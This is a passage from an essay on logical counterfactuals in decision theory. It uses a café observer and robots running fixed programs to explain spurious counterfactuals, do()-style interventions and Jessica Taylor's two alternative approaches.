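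The observer in the café could make the same mistakes. Once he has proved that the woman orders tea, both "If she orders coffee, she lies awake" and "If she orders coffee, she sleeps for a week" are true in standard logic, so neither helps him work out what she gave up. If he thinks instead that she would order coffee only after a stroke, coffee will look terrible to him because of the stroke.

The observer can still define an alternative because he isn't part of the mechanism he is studying. Demski and Garrabrant point out that counterfactuals seem easy from the outside, because whoever describes the problem has already separated the agent from everything else and can put a different agent in its place. The observer can take his model of the café, replace whatever produces the woman's order with "coffee", and calculate that she gets a coffee and lies awake.

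A similar idea may help programs that reason about themselves. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes a fix that, according to one reader, amounts to this kind of intervention, which causality researchers write as do(). The reader agreed that the fix solves the five-and-ten problem but warned that it might fail on other problems.

Changing one act while holding everything else fixed can mislead an observer when other people's behaviour also depends on the program. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, a program applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. If an observer changes a single act to "steal" and leaves the interviewer's opinion unchanged, stealing looks profitable, even though the interviewer wouldn't have hired a program that regularly stole.

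### Changing the program instead of its output

Jessica Taylor discussed the same difficulty in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, which Worley had read before stating the puzzle. A robot learns that it runs on program A and then takes action X, although it feels that it could have taken action Y. Later, it simulates program A and finds that A always outputs X in that situation. A world in which A outputs Y is therefore a contradiction, like one in which 2 + 2 = 5. Researchers call such worlds logical counterfactuals. Taylor thinks no good theory of them is possible and proposes two replacements.

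One option is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can work out what would follow from each action and choose between them. After it acts, it has no alternatives left to compare. This is close to the account Worley came to favour, and it has a similar weakness. Taylor notes that two agents with different knowledge will find it hard to agree on whether one of them chose well. A perfect predictor could not ask whether the woman was right to avoid coffee.

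Taylor prefers the other replacement, in which the robot would have had a different program if it had taken Y. It would then have read "B" instead of "A" when it looked at its code, so no contradiction arises. The drawback is that more of the past has to change, since the programmers must have written B.

A critic objected that the most likely world in which the robot has a different program might be very different from ours. Suppose a robot has learned that turning left always pays $10 and turning right pays $5. A robot that turned right despite that experience might live in a world where turning right usually pays $100. If our robot bases its choice on that world, it will turn right and get $5. Taylor agreed that this is a problem, but thought it even stranger to imagine a program built to collect the most money deliberately taking less. It is easier to believe that a robot that turns right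 has a different goal or isn't maximising anything. Taylor accepts that the theory isn't yet well worked out.

Another reader suggested changing as little as possible, by imagining a program exactly like A except that it outputs Y in this one situation. This avoids the strange worlds but leaves the robot's goals unchanged. A woman who differed from the actual one only in saying "coffee" this morning would still care about her sleep, and would regret her order that night. Comparing the two women lets an observer work out how coffee would have harmed the actual woman, but not whether she ordered tea *because* she cares about sleep.

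To find out whether her choice of tea depended on how much she values sleep, he has to change the part of her that makes her value sleep and leave the menu and her beliefs alone. If he understands her brain completely, he can make this change in his model and see what she orders. If she orders coffee, it did, and he could not have learned this from any record of her behaviour. But he still has to decide which part of the mechanism to change. Armstrong's example of the button-pressing machine suggests that someone can read a whole program and still not know which parts of it are values and which are habits, constraints or mistakes.
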